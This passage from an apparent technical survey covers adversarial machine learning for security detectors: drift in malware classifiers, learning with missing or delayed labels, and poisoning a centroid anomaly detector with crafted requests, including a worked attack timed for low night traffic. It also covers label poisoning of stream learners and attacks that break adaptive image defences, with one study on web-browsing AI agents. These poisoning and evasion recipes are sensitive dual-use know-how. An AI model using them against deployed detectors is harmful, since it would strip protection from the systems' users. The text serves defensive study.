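The bounds for drifting data assume that correct labels arrive promptly and that the drift has a known limit. Operators of malware and intrusion detectors can rarely rely on either assumption. An analyst may need days to decide whether a program is malicious, and operators find out how fast malicious programs change by watching their detectors fail. Attackers also supply some of the data the detectors learn from.

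### Testing in order of time

Researchers long tested malware detectors by shuffling a collection of programs, training on one part and testing on the rest. A detector tested this way may be trained on programs from 2016 and tested on one from 2014, which is easier than classifying programs newer than its training data, as it must in use. Tesseract, a framework that Pendlebury and colleagues published in 2019, requires every training program to be older than every test program. According to *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026), Tesseract revealed that biases in time and in the make-up of the test data had inflated the reported performance of malware classifiers.

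The second bias arises because a detector's score depends on the share of test programs that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 test programs are malicious, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% are malicious, it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so fewer than half are correct. The usual summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malicious programs caught. For the same detector, it falls from 0.94 in the first test to 0.62 in the second.

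Tesseract also replaces the single test score with a curve of month-by-month performance, summarised by the area under it. Such a curve can fall steeply. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. If the fall was steady, the score averaged about 0.88 over those months, which is a better measure of the protection users had than the score at either end.

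Chen, Ding and Wagner have analysts label a limited number of new apps, then retrain the classifier on them. The choice of apps matters because most new ones resemble apps that the classifier already handles well. They train a network to place similar apps close together, and send analysts the apps that fit badly among their neighbours. Compared with the best earlier selection method, this lowered the share of malware missed from 14% to 9% and the share of harmless apps flagged from 0.86% to 0.48%. Among 10,000 apps of which 1,000 are malicious, missed malware would fall from 140 apps to 90, and false alarms from 77 to 43. The result depends on analysts labelling correctly, and the malware in the collection was not written to fool this classifier.

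### Setting unfamiliar programs aside

A detector can also decline to classify a program that looks unlike anything it has learned from. Transcend does this with conformal evaluation. The detector first makes a prediction, say "harmless". It then measures how badly the program fits the harmless class, and computes the share of known harmless programs that fit as badly or worse. If only 3 out of 1,000 do, the share is 0.3%, which is below a threshold of 1%, so the detector sets the program aside for an analyst.

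The threshold determines how many programs analysts must review. If nothing has drifted, about 1% of ordinary programs fall below a 1% threshold, so a service that scans 100,000 programs a day sends analysts about 1,000 of them even without any new malware. According to Michel and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues later found Transcend's original thresholds badly calibrated and replaced them with a sounder rejection rule.

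Unlike the learners that can abstain, such a detector has no guarantee against an attacker who picks the inputs. It detects programs that look unusual, but malware that closely imitates harmless software fits the harmless class well, so the detector accepts it with confidence.

### Drift alarms and steadier features

Most systems in use wait for signs of drift before updating the model. Some of the drift detectors Michel and colleagues discuss count the classifier's errors, so they need labels. Others work without labels by comparing recent inputs with earlier ones. TEDA-CDD, for example, keeps a reference model of the data and raises an alarm when the current model differs too much from it. But without labels, a detector can't detect when the correct label for an input changes and the input looks the same, such as when thieves start using a legitimate remote-access program.

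Either way the update comes after the damage has begun, and Michel and colleagues argue that the defender is therefore always behind. They try to prevent the problem by choosing features that change little. Their stability score combines a feature's change from one period to the next with its total change since the start. The total is needed because a feature that grows by 1% a week looks stable every week but is 68% higher after a year.

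The candidate features describe who communicates with whom on a network. An attacker can easily change the size of the packets in a port scan, but the scan still has to contact many ports, and a flood of requests still has to converge on its victim. Michel and colleagues trained detectors on UGR16, a public collection of network traffic, and never updated them. They measured how well detection held up using their own metric, retained expectancy. In the last test interval, it was 0.60 for the stable features, 0.52 for features based on groups of connected machines, and 0.38 for the basic traffic records. Choosing features well slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it. The attackers in the data also did not know which features the detector used.

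### Attacks the detector has forgotten

A detector that updates on every batch may have to relearn a returning attack from scratch, as Knapińska and Furdek (2026) show in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*. Their detectors monitor optical fibres for six kinds of interference, including jamming and attacks that squeeze the fibre to scramble the light.

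The proposed remedy is to store old attack samples and replay them. The detector classifies 100 measurements, waits for their labels, and computes its accuracy. If accuracy is below a threshold such as 90%, the system rebalances the batch before training on it. For example, if the batch has 4 attack samples, the system replaces 46 of the harmless samples with stored attack samples, so that half the batch is attacks. Without rebalancing, the few new attack samples would hardly affect the update.

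Replay halved the variation in accuracy between attack types when an attack returned. It also recovered in 6% fewer batches than a rival method that adds a layer to the neural network. Its advantage over plain updating is less clear. According to the abstract, replay shortened recovery by 37%, but according to the introduction, the combination of replay and the deeper network did. Replay keeps the attack examples that a short window would discard, much as storing old filters as experts does. But it assumes that, before each update, the operator can go back and mark every intrusion the detector missed.

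### A filter that never learns what it blocked

Labels are often missing in a systematic way. Recipients may report spam that a filter delivers, but usually nobody reads the messages it blocks, so nobody finds out whether they were harmless. Theorists call this apple tasting, after someone who has to taste an apple to learn whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses spam filtering as an example. The game is the ordinary prediction game, except that the adversary reveals the label only when the learner lets the input through.

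A filter that treats its own blocking decisions as correct may never correct them. If it wrongly classifies all mail from some company as spam, it blocks that mail forever, and its records show no errors. To find such mistakes, it has to let through some messages that it classifies as harmful.

Helmbold and colleagues worked out in 2000 how many mistakes this costs. Take an ordinary learner that receives every label, and suppose that in the realizable setting it delivers at most A harmful messages and blocks at most B harmless ones. With apple-tasting feedback, a randomised version of it makes at most

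A + 2√(TB)

expected mistakes over T rounds. The second term comes from a simple trade-off. Suppose the learner delivers each message it would otherwise block with probability p. Over T rounds, it delivers at most pT harmful messages this way. Each time the ordinary learner would wrongly block harmless mail, the new one blocks on average fewer than 1/p such messages before it delivers one and discovers the error. That adds at most B/p mistakes. The sum pT + B/p is smallest at p = √(B/T), where it equals 2√(TB).

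For the 1,024 threshold rules, halving makes at most ten mistakes, counting both kinds. Over a million messages, the learner would deliver about one in 316 of the messages it would otherwise block, and its bound rises to 6,335 mistakes. A simpler learner makes at most 1,023 mistakes however long the game lasts, all of them harmful messages delivered. It delivers every message that at least one surviving rule would pass, so it never blocks a harmless message, and each of its mistakes reveals a label and eliminates a rule.

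Raman and colleagues proved that in the realizable setting, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class. Every finite class belongs to the first group, though the constant may be enormous. To distinguish the groups, they use trees like Littlestone's, but each path ends as soon as it has w harmless labels. The effective width W is the smallest w for which the class can't shatter such trees of unlimited depth. The number of mistakes is constant if W = 1 and of order √((W − 1)T) if W is larger but finite.

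When a learner sees labels only for the messages it delivers, two classes with Littlestone dimension 1 can differ greatly in difficulty. In the first class, each rule blocks exactly one sender and accepts all others. The learner makes at most one mistake, as it would with full feedback, because it delivers the harmful message and so sees its label. In the second class, each rule accepts exactly one sender and blocks all others. Suppose 1,000 senders each send 1,000 messages, one sender after another, and at most one sender is harmless. A learner that tests every sender by delivering one message from each lets through about 1,000 harmful messages. A learner that tests nobody may block all 1,000 messages from the harmless sender, whereas with full feedback it would have learned about that sender after one mistake. A defender with an approved list therefore has a harder learning problem than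 one with a list of known offenders, though the approved list may still be safer.

When no rule is perfect, the loss of feedback matters less. Raman and colleagues proved that the best possible regret over T rounds lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension. With full feedback, the regret is also of order √(LT), so missing labels increase the regret by at most a factor of order √(log T). For L = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 1,100 and 35,000. But they count harmful messages that the learner delivers in order to learn as ordinary mistakes. That may be acceptable to a mail provider, which can deliver a few thousand extra advertisements, but a hospital can't run suspected ransomware to check its detector.

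With malware, the defender can often avoid this danger by running a blocked program on an isolated machine or giving it to an analyst. The calculation still applies, except that the defender has to carry out inspections instead of suffering attacks. With p at one in 316, the defender would inspect about 3,200 of every million blocked programs. These have to be chosen partly at random, because inspecting only borderline cases would miss the harmless programs that the detector blocks with confidence.

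Apple tasting also assumes that the learner finds out the true label of every input it delivers. Recipients recognise most spam, but effective spyware may go unnoticed for months. A detector for such attacks therefore gets unreliable feedback whether it blocks an input or lets it through.

The number of mistakes also depends on the order in which the learner classifies inputs. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* by Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), the learner has the whole set of inputs from the start and chooses which to classify next, as an analyst with a backlog of quarantined files can. Suppose some threshold on a real-valued suspicion score correctly separates harmful files from harmless ones. The learner releases files from the lowest score upward until one turns out to be harmful. That is its only mistake, because it then blocks the remaining files, which all have higher scores.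 If an attacker chose the order, the learner could make a mistake in every round.

For other classes, Devale and colleagues found that the number of mistakes on n files either stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows like √n up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to n, which happens only if the VC dimension is infinite. So working through a backlog is about as hard as learning from random data, even with half the feedback missing. They also cite a 2025 result by Chase and Mehalel on the ordinary version of apple tasting, where a learner that doesn't randomise can do worse than one that does by a factor of √(log T) over T rounds, or about 4 for a million rounds.

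### Labels that arrive late

Even when every label arrives, it may come too late for the next decision. Suppose that the label of each file arrives just in time for the τ-th round after it. A defender can then run τ copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy decides every τ-th file and has all its earlier labels when its turn comes. Each copy plays T/τ rounds, and its regret is at most √((T/τ) ln N / 2). Adding up the τ copies gives

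regret ≤ √(τT ln N / 2),

which is the ordinary bound multiplied by √τ.

If 1,000 files arrive each day and analysts need ten days to label a file, then τ is 10,000. With 1,024 detectors and a million files, the bound rises from 1,862 mistakes to about 186,000, or 19% of the files. Mistake bounds grow by an even larger factor. An attacker can repeat each of the ten scores that fool the halving learner until its first label arrives, which turns ten mistakes into 100,000.

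These bounds measure delay by the number of files that arrive while a label is pending, which the attacker partly controls. An attacker who sends ten times as many files in the same ten days makes the delay ten times longer in the theory. A defender can counter this by treating near-identical files as one. If 5,000 copies of a program need only one verdict, the detector may still let them all through before the label arrives, but it has only one program to learn, and an analyst who sees the surge can examine that program first.

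### Dragging an anomaly detector

Some intrusion detectors learn a model of normal traffic without labels and flag whatever departs from it, so they can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. They have to keep updating because normal traffic changes, but nobody checks the data they learn from. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated what an attacker can do by manipulating this unchecked data.

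Kloft and Laskov's detector represents each request to a web server as a point in space. It keeps the average of past requests, called the centroid, and flags any request that lies farther from the centroid than a fixed radius. It adds each request it accepts to the average. To get a particular exploit accepted, an attacker sends harmless-looking requests that lie just inside the radius, in the direction of the exploit. Each one moves the average slightly toward the exploit, until the exploit falls within the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, since attackers can often observe similar traffic.

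Measure the distance the centroid has moved in radii. If the detector averages n requests and gives each new one a weight of 1/n, one request at the edge moves the centroid by 1/n. The effect of i such requests depends on whether the detector forgets:

- With a fixed window of n requests, every attack request has the same weight, so the centroid moves i/n.
- With unlimited memory and n requests at the start, each attack request has less weight than the one before. The total is 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i), which is at most ln(1 + i/n).

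The attacker therefore needs nD requests to move the first detector by D radii, and at least n(e^D − 1) to move the second. With n = 1,000 and no other traffic, the numbers are:

| Distance in radii | Fixed window | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | 179 | 196 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Over long distances, unlimited memory gives strong protection. But the 20 real exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 web requests, and at such distances the two columns hardly differ. The more important advantage of unlimited memory is that n keeps growing. After a million normal requests, the attacker needs about 196,000 requests to move the boundary 0.179 radii, compared with 179 for a detector that remembers only the last thousand.

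The fixed-window formula assumes that the detector removes the current average when a new request arrives. It also holds on average if the detector removes a random old request, and roughly if it removes the oldest. Kloft and Laskov expected better protection from removing the old request most similar to the new one, since this keeps the remembered traffic varied. In simulations with this rule, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of requests, and with many features it was faster than against the plain average. On real web traffic, the attacker had to replace 2% to 35% of a 250-request window (5 to 88 requests).

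### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

These numbers assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Normal requests pull the centroid back, and the pull gets stronger the further the centroid has moved. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic. An attack request moves the centroid outwards by 1/n, while a normal one moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

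ν/(1 − ν).

After i requests of both kinds, the expected displacement is this limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i.

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centroid by 0.111 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. If n is 1,000, the nearest of the 20 exploits, at 0.058 radii, comes within reach after about 820 requests, only 82 of them from the attacker. The furthest, at 0.179 radii, stays out of reach on average. To reach an exploit at distance D, the attacker needs a share ν of at least D/(1 + D), which is 5.5% for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the furthest. Kloft and Laskov suggest that such shares could be impractical on a busy site.

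However, the attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the requests in the detector's memory. Suppose a site receives 10,000 requests by day and 500 by night, and its detector has a window of 1,000 requests. An attacker who spreads 100 requests over the day has a 1% share and achieves almost nothing. If the same 100 requests arrive at night, the share is 17%, and by morning the centroid has moved by about 0.079 radii, enough for the nearest exploit to evade detection.

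The limit also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all normal requests. In reality, as the centroid moves away, some normal requests fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. The operator monitors the share of normal requests that the detector rejects, and if it exceeds a cap α, the system returns to an earlier safe state. The limit then becomes

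(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058, slightly more than the 0.053 from the simpler formula. In simulated attacks with the furthest exploit, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, consistent with the predicted threshold of 15.2%. With the nearest exploit, the attacker failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%, and the predicted threshold was 5.5%. Theories of poisoning rarely match real traffic this closely, but this detector is also very simple.

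### Why forgetting cuts both ways

A defender choosing the window length has to weigh drift against both poisoning and sampling error. Suppose the centre of normal traffic moves by 0.0001 radii per request. A detector with a window of 1,000 trails it by 0.1 radii, and an attacker who sends all the traffic needs 179 requests to reach the furthest exploit. With a window of 10,000, the attacker needs 1,790 requests, but the detector trails by a full radius and rejects much of the normal traffic. The lag and the number of requests the attacker needs both grow in proportion to the window, so any security gained from a longer window comes with a matching loss of accuracy. With unlimited memory, the lag keeps growing, and a detector that starts with 1,000 requests is about one radius behind after 20,000 more.

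A long memory helps less against an attacker with a limited share of steady traffic. The limit ν/(1 − ν) doesn't depend on the window length, and it is the same for unlimited memory because it comes from the same balance between attack requests and normal ones. A longer memory only delays the attacker. With a 10% share, the nearest exploit takes about 1,270 requests against a detector that starts with 1,000 requests and forgets nothing, compared with 820 for the fixed window.

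But a very short window makes the centroid fluctuate more, and an attacker can wait for a favorable fluctuation. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies that, with ν = 10%, the displacement has a standard deviation of at most 0.025 radii for a window of 1,000 and 0.079 for a window of 100. The furthest exploit is at least 2.7 standard deviations beyond the average displacement with the window of 1,000. With the window of 100, it may be less than one, so chance could occasionally move the centroid far enough for the detector to accept the exploit.

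The cap on false alarms creates a similar conflict. A rise in rejected normal requests may mean that someone is poisoning the detector, or that the website has a new page that visitors use differently. A system that returns to an old state in both cases is safe from poisoning but can't adapt to changes like the new page, which is the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov propose collecting data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that the operator can estimate the false alarm rate reliably. Waiting 24 hours delays adaptation by a day but gives people time to investigate.

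Another defence, by Cretu and colleagues, trains many small models on different parts of the data and discards any example that some of them flag as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov accept that this removes small numbers of attacks that end up in a training set by accident, but they point out that an attacker who knows the small models can still send examples that all of them classify as normal.

### Poisoned streams and false drift alarms

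Detectors that learn from labels are open to poisoning through the labels too. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five standard stream learners on IoTID20, a collection of traffic from household devices connected to the internet. In one experiment they replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, and in another they added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. They also ran the Early Drift Detection Method, which raises an alarm when errors start to come closer together. The table gives the results for three of the learners when 40% of the labels were wrong:

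| Learner | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Alarms, clean | Alarms, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 0 | 15 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 2 | 5 |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13 | 13 |

The first two learners, which combine many decision trees, did far worse than guessing and raised more drift alarms, although the traffic had not changed. Noise had a similar effect on Leveraging Bagging, which fell to 60.7% with 24 alarms when 40% of the examples were noisy. In a live system, such false alarms can do further damage, because the usual response is to reset the classifier and retrain it on recent data, which under attack is poisoned. Nwokoye and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not measure the effect of these resets.

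The single decision tree's scores suggest that it appeared immune to poisoning only because it had learned nothing useful. Its accuracy, precision and F1 score are exactly those of a classifier that always predicts the more common class, which makes up 94.2% of the test data. It also raised 13 alarms when there was no attack. When all the labels were wrong, it switched to always predicting the rarer class, and its accuracy fell to 5.8%. As in the spam filter example at the start, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a detector works when the classes are this unequal.

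The defence in these experiments is a form of adversarial training. The system applies the same kind of attack to every training batch and also trains on the altered examples. Against noise, this helped Leveraging Bagging, the learner that needed it most. At 40% noise, its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 90.4%, and its alarms fell from 24 to 2. Its accuracy on clean data also rose, from 89.4% to 94.8%, but the Hoeffding Tree's fell from 94.2% to 68.6%.

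The defence did more harm than the wrong labels it was meant to counter. Without any attack, it reduced Streaming Random Patches from 93.6% to 11.2%. When all the labels were wrong, the same defended learner reached 90.6%. This is probably because the defence also flips labels. It adds a mislabelled copy of every example when the data is clean, and restores the correct labels when all of them have already been flipped. The 90.6% is therefore poor evidence of robustness, since no operator expects every label to be wrong.

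The defended version of Streaming Random Patches also raised no drift alarms, either on clean data or with 40% of the labels wrong, even though it misclassified more than 80% of the traffic. The alarm goes off when the error rate rises, and this learner's error rate was high from the start. An operator who took the lack of alarms to mean that the classifier was working would have kept it running.

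A companion study of disguised inputs instead of poisoned data, *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* by Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern in a milder form. The best adversarially trained learners kept 98.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 99.3% on clean traffic. They raised fewer drift alarms than ordinary learners, but their accuracy during the stream was lower and less steady. The 98.5% is probably optimistic, because the test reused records the learners had already trained on. The simulated attacker also stopped improving after its first few changes, so a more persistent one might have found disguises that it missed.

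## Image classifiers trained and updated in rounds against an attacker

A defender can train a classifier before deployment on inputs that a program has altered to fool it, as with the attack oracles described earlier. Researchers have studied this mostly on photographs, where the changes an attacker may make are easy to state, such as shifting each colour value by a few steps. This kind of training is itself a game in rounds, so regret bounds can apply to it.

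### Training as a repeated game

Feige, Mansour and Schapire described such a game in 2015. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) extended it to infinite hypothesis classes and to more than two labels. Each input has at most k altered versions, and the learner can list them all during training. An adversary distributes weight over the altered versions of each training example, and the learner responds with the classifier in its hypothesis class H that has the lowest weighted error. The adversary then multiplies the weight of every version that fooled this classifier by 1 + η and rescales the weights. This is Hedge with altered versions as the experts, except that errors raise a weight instead of lowering it, because the adversary is trying to cause them. After T rounds, the learner keeps all T classifiers and picks one at random for each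 new input.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has three altered versions, and H contains three classifiers. A is wrong only on version 1, B only on version 2 and C only on version 3. With η = 1, and a learner that breaks ties in alphabetical order, the game goes as follows:

| Round | Weights of versions 1, 2, 3 | Learner's answer | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 0.33 |
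| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | B | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | C | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 0.33 |

The attacker can defeat any single classifier by sending the version that fools it. A classifier picked at random from the three is wrong a third of the time, whichever version the attacker sends. A majority vote of the three is always right, because each version fools only one of them. In general, the vote is wrong on an altered version only if at least half the classifiers are wrong, so its robust error is at most twice that of the random choice.

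Hedge's bound gives the number of rounds needed. In each round, the learner's answer does at least as well against the current weights as the best mixture would. Over T rounds, the version of an example that fools the learner most often does so at most √(T ln k / 2) more times than the adversary's weighted average. The final mixture's robust error on the training set is therefore within √(ln k / (2T)) of the best that any mixture can achieve. With k = 3, 55 rounds bring it to within 0.1. Attias and colleagues give a much more conservative bound of 4n log(k)/ε² rounds for n training examples, or about 22 million for 50,000 images with the same k and ε = 0.1.

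They also prove that the mixture performs about as well on new inputs if the training set has on the order of (d k log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of H. This is of little use for photographs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, describes each image by 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. In most experiments, the attacker may change each value by up to 8, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of k, so 435,000 would still be enough for an error within 0.1 of the best. But no computer could store the weights, and the required training set grows with k itself. (Hanneke and Shaeiri's later result removes k from the sample size when some classifier in H is perfectly robust.)

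### An opponent who knows the random draw

In this game, the learner responds to the adversary's whole set of weights, rather than training on a single altered version drawn at random from them. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, warn that shortcuts of this second kind can ruin the result.

Suppose an image has ten altered versions, and H contains ten specialists and a generalist. Each specialist has a loss of 0 on one version and 1 on the other nine, while the generalist has a loss of 0.1 on all ten. A learner that sees which version is drawn always picks the matching specialist, so its loss is 0 in every round. But every mixture of specialists has a loss of at least 0.9 on some version. A learner that responded to equal weights on all ten versions would choose the generalist, because each specialist has an average loss of 0.9.

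Pokutta and Xu's own counterexample has a similar form, with points in the plane instead of classifiers. A method published in 2015 scores at least 1 in every round, but its final solution scores at most −0.2 in the worst case, whereas the theorem published with the method implies a score close to 1. A point that the method never chooses scores 0.

The theorem fails because Hedge and similar algorithms guarantee low regret only if the opponent commits to a move before the random draw, and in both examples the opponent moves after it. Pokutta and Xu call such an opponent anticipatory. They call an algorithm a strong learner if its regret stays low even against an anticipatory opponent, and a weak learner if its regret stays low only when the current draw is secret. Hedge is a weak learner if it follows one expert drawn at random, and a strong learner if it uses the weighted average of all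 of them, because then there is no draw to anticipate.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an adversary can make any deterministic learner err in every round, because that result applies to a learner that must answer either "flag" or "pass". A learner that may answer 0.6, and loses 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the label, never has to risk losing a full point in a round. Players can make such fractional moves during training, but a deployed filter has to either block a message or let it through.

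The same distinction matters after training. If one of the three cat classifiers is picked at random, an attacker who learns which one is in use can fool it every time. A majority vote involves no random choice for the attacker to learn.

### How adversarial training departs from the game

Engineers who want robust neural networks usually use adversarial training, which replaces the weights with a single altered version of each image. A search program serves as an imperfect attack oracle. It starts from the original image and takes perhaps ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and returns to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the altered image.

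The guarantees for the game don't carry over. One main reason is that a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two good networks can give a bad one, and a small step that reduces the loss may lead away from the best network. The learner in the game could always find the best answer to the current weights, but nobody knows how to do this for large networks. Pokutta and Xu describe the exact problem as intractable and the methods in use as heuristics.

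The second is that engineers deploy one network, usually from near the end of training, and discard the rest. In the cat example, a learner that trains only on the latest attack may switch from A to B when version 1 fools A, then from B to C, and then from C back to A. Some version fools each classifier it could deploy, while a vote over one full cycle is always right. A real network changes gradually and keeps some of what it learned earlier, so it doesn't have to cycle this way, but no theorem rules it out.

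### Models that change while in use

An adversarially trained network still makes errors, and if it never changes, an attacker can repeat them. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that for this reason any fixed model is a "sitting duck", and that a classifier under attack has to keep changing after deployment. His simplest attack sends ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then keeps sending that image. If the classifier errs on 2% of CIFAR-10 images, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error, and the error rate over 10,000 attempts is about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack at 5%, the classifier could err on only about one in 10,000 ordinary images.

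Adding a fixed amount of randomness to a classifier doesn't stop an attacker from reusing an image that fools it. If the classifier's most likely answer to an image is wrong, an attacker who submits that image repeatedly can get wrong answers more than half the time. Goodfellow's example of a changing defence is a classifier that stores every input and abstains when it receives one again. The attacker can then exploit each error only once, and so does no better than the classifier's ordinary error rate.

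This holds only while the attacker has to look for errors on the live system. An attacker with a copy of the model can collect 10,000 different errors in private, by trying about 500,000 natural images at an ordinary error rate of 2%, and then send each one once, for an error rate of 100%. An attacker could also add a little noise to each repeated image so that it no longer matches exactly. Legitimate users often send duplicates as well. Goodfellow presented the defence only as proof that a changing model can do something no fixed model can. The patching learner in the first section showed that never repeating an error is not enough for a good defence.

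Changing the model helps more when each attempt is risky for the attacker. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded door into accepting them as an employee risks arrest each time. But an attacker trying to get a faked photograph past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and then spread the one that passes. Goodfellow therefore suggested combining a changing model with abstention, requests for correct labels and limits on the number of queries.

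### Defences that adjust to each input

Many of the changing defences that researchers built were less ambitious. They adjust the image or the network afresh for each input and keep no record of past attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them with attacks designed for each defence. They assumed that the attacker knows the network and the adjustment procedure, but not the outcome of random draws. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that five of the defences classified correctly, with changes of up to 8 per colour value:

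| Defence | Reported | Measured | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hand-designed correction of the image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Correction that also uses other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Cleaning with a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

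All nine papers overstated their results. Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly worse. Others improved on an undefended network but fell far short of ordinary adversarial training, which takes much less computation to run.

The original tests often used attacks that did not suit the defence. For the first defence in the table, the developers tested the defended network on images altered to fool the underlying one. But their attack program returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the underlying network, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues used a program that always returns its strongest attempt, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

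Later evaluations have followed the same pattern. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Its developers reported 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. A proper attack has to trace the effect of each colour value through all the steps, which takes so much memory that earlier attackers used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved only the intermediate images and recomputed each step when needed. Under this attack, accuracy was 45.7% with one purification per image and 42.8% with the average of 50. Both figures are below those for the first three networks in the table without any defence, although the test images and attacks were not identical.

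*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports an even larger drop for simple defences of AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With image compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence to 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

These results are evidence against defences that follow a known procedure for each input. They apply less to Goodfellow's proposal, because a model that learns from past attacks may change in ways the attacker can't predict.

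### Updating for new kinds of attack

A defender can also retrain the network whenever a new kind of attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of attack, which the defender learned about one at a time. The first limits the total change to the image, the second warps the image slightly, the third limits the change to each colour value, and the fourth shifts the image's colours. After initial training, each update was a short round of further adversarial training.

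The table compares two ways of updating the network. The first trains only on the newest attack, while the second also replays old attacks and adds a penalty described below. Each row gives the network's accuracy under each attack after training, then the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack known so far.

| Method | Newest attack | Total change | Warping | Change per value | Colour shift | All known | Hours |
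|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | Total change | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 69.7% | 8.7 |
| | Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 2.8 |
| | Change per value | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 8.0% | 1.6 |
| | Colour shift | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Replay and penalty | Total change | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 17.2 |
| | Warping | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 55.8% | 3.5 |
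| | Change per value | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.7% | 2.9 |
| | Colour shift | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

A network trained only on the newest attack loses its robustness to earlier ones. Training on warping raises its accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but two updates later that accuracy has fallen back to 3.9%. An attacker who knows all four attacks can then fool the network on 97.5% of images, mostly with attacks it had already trained on.

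Replay works much like the adversary's weights in the training game, but it weights kinds of attack instead of altered versions. For each batch of images, the training program picks one known attack at random, with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under it. The program therefore picks an attack more often when the network is forgetting it. Replay alone brings the final figure for all four attacks to 29.4%, and adding the penalty raises it to 34.9%.

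The penalty is proportional to how far an attack can move the network's scores for the ten classes. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between the network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances the two attacks can move these scores, plus a small sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that withstands one also withstands the other fairly well. During training, however, the defender can limit only the movement caused by known attacks, so the theorem does not guarantee protection against a new attack that moves the scores much further.

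In the experiment, the penalty helped against attacks that the network had not yet been trained on. After the initial training, accuracy under warping was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The difference matters because the old network stays in use until the update is ready. The penalty doubled the initial training time and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%.

Each update took about three hours. Training a new network on the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61 hours and reached 37.4% under all four. Training it on one random attack per batch instead took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, two other image datasets, training a new network gave better results than updating, so the better choice may depend on how quickly the defender needs protection.

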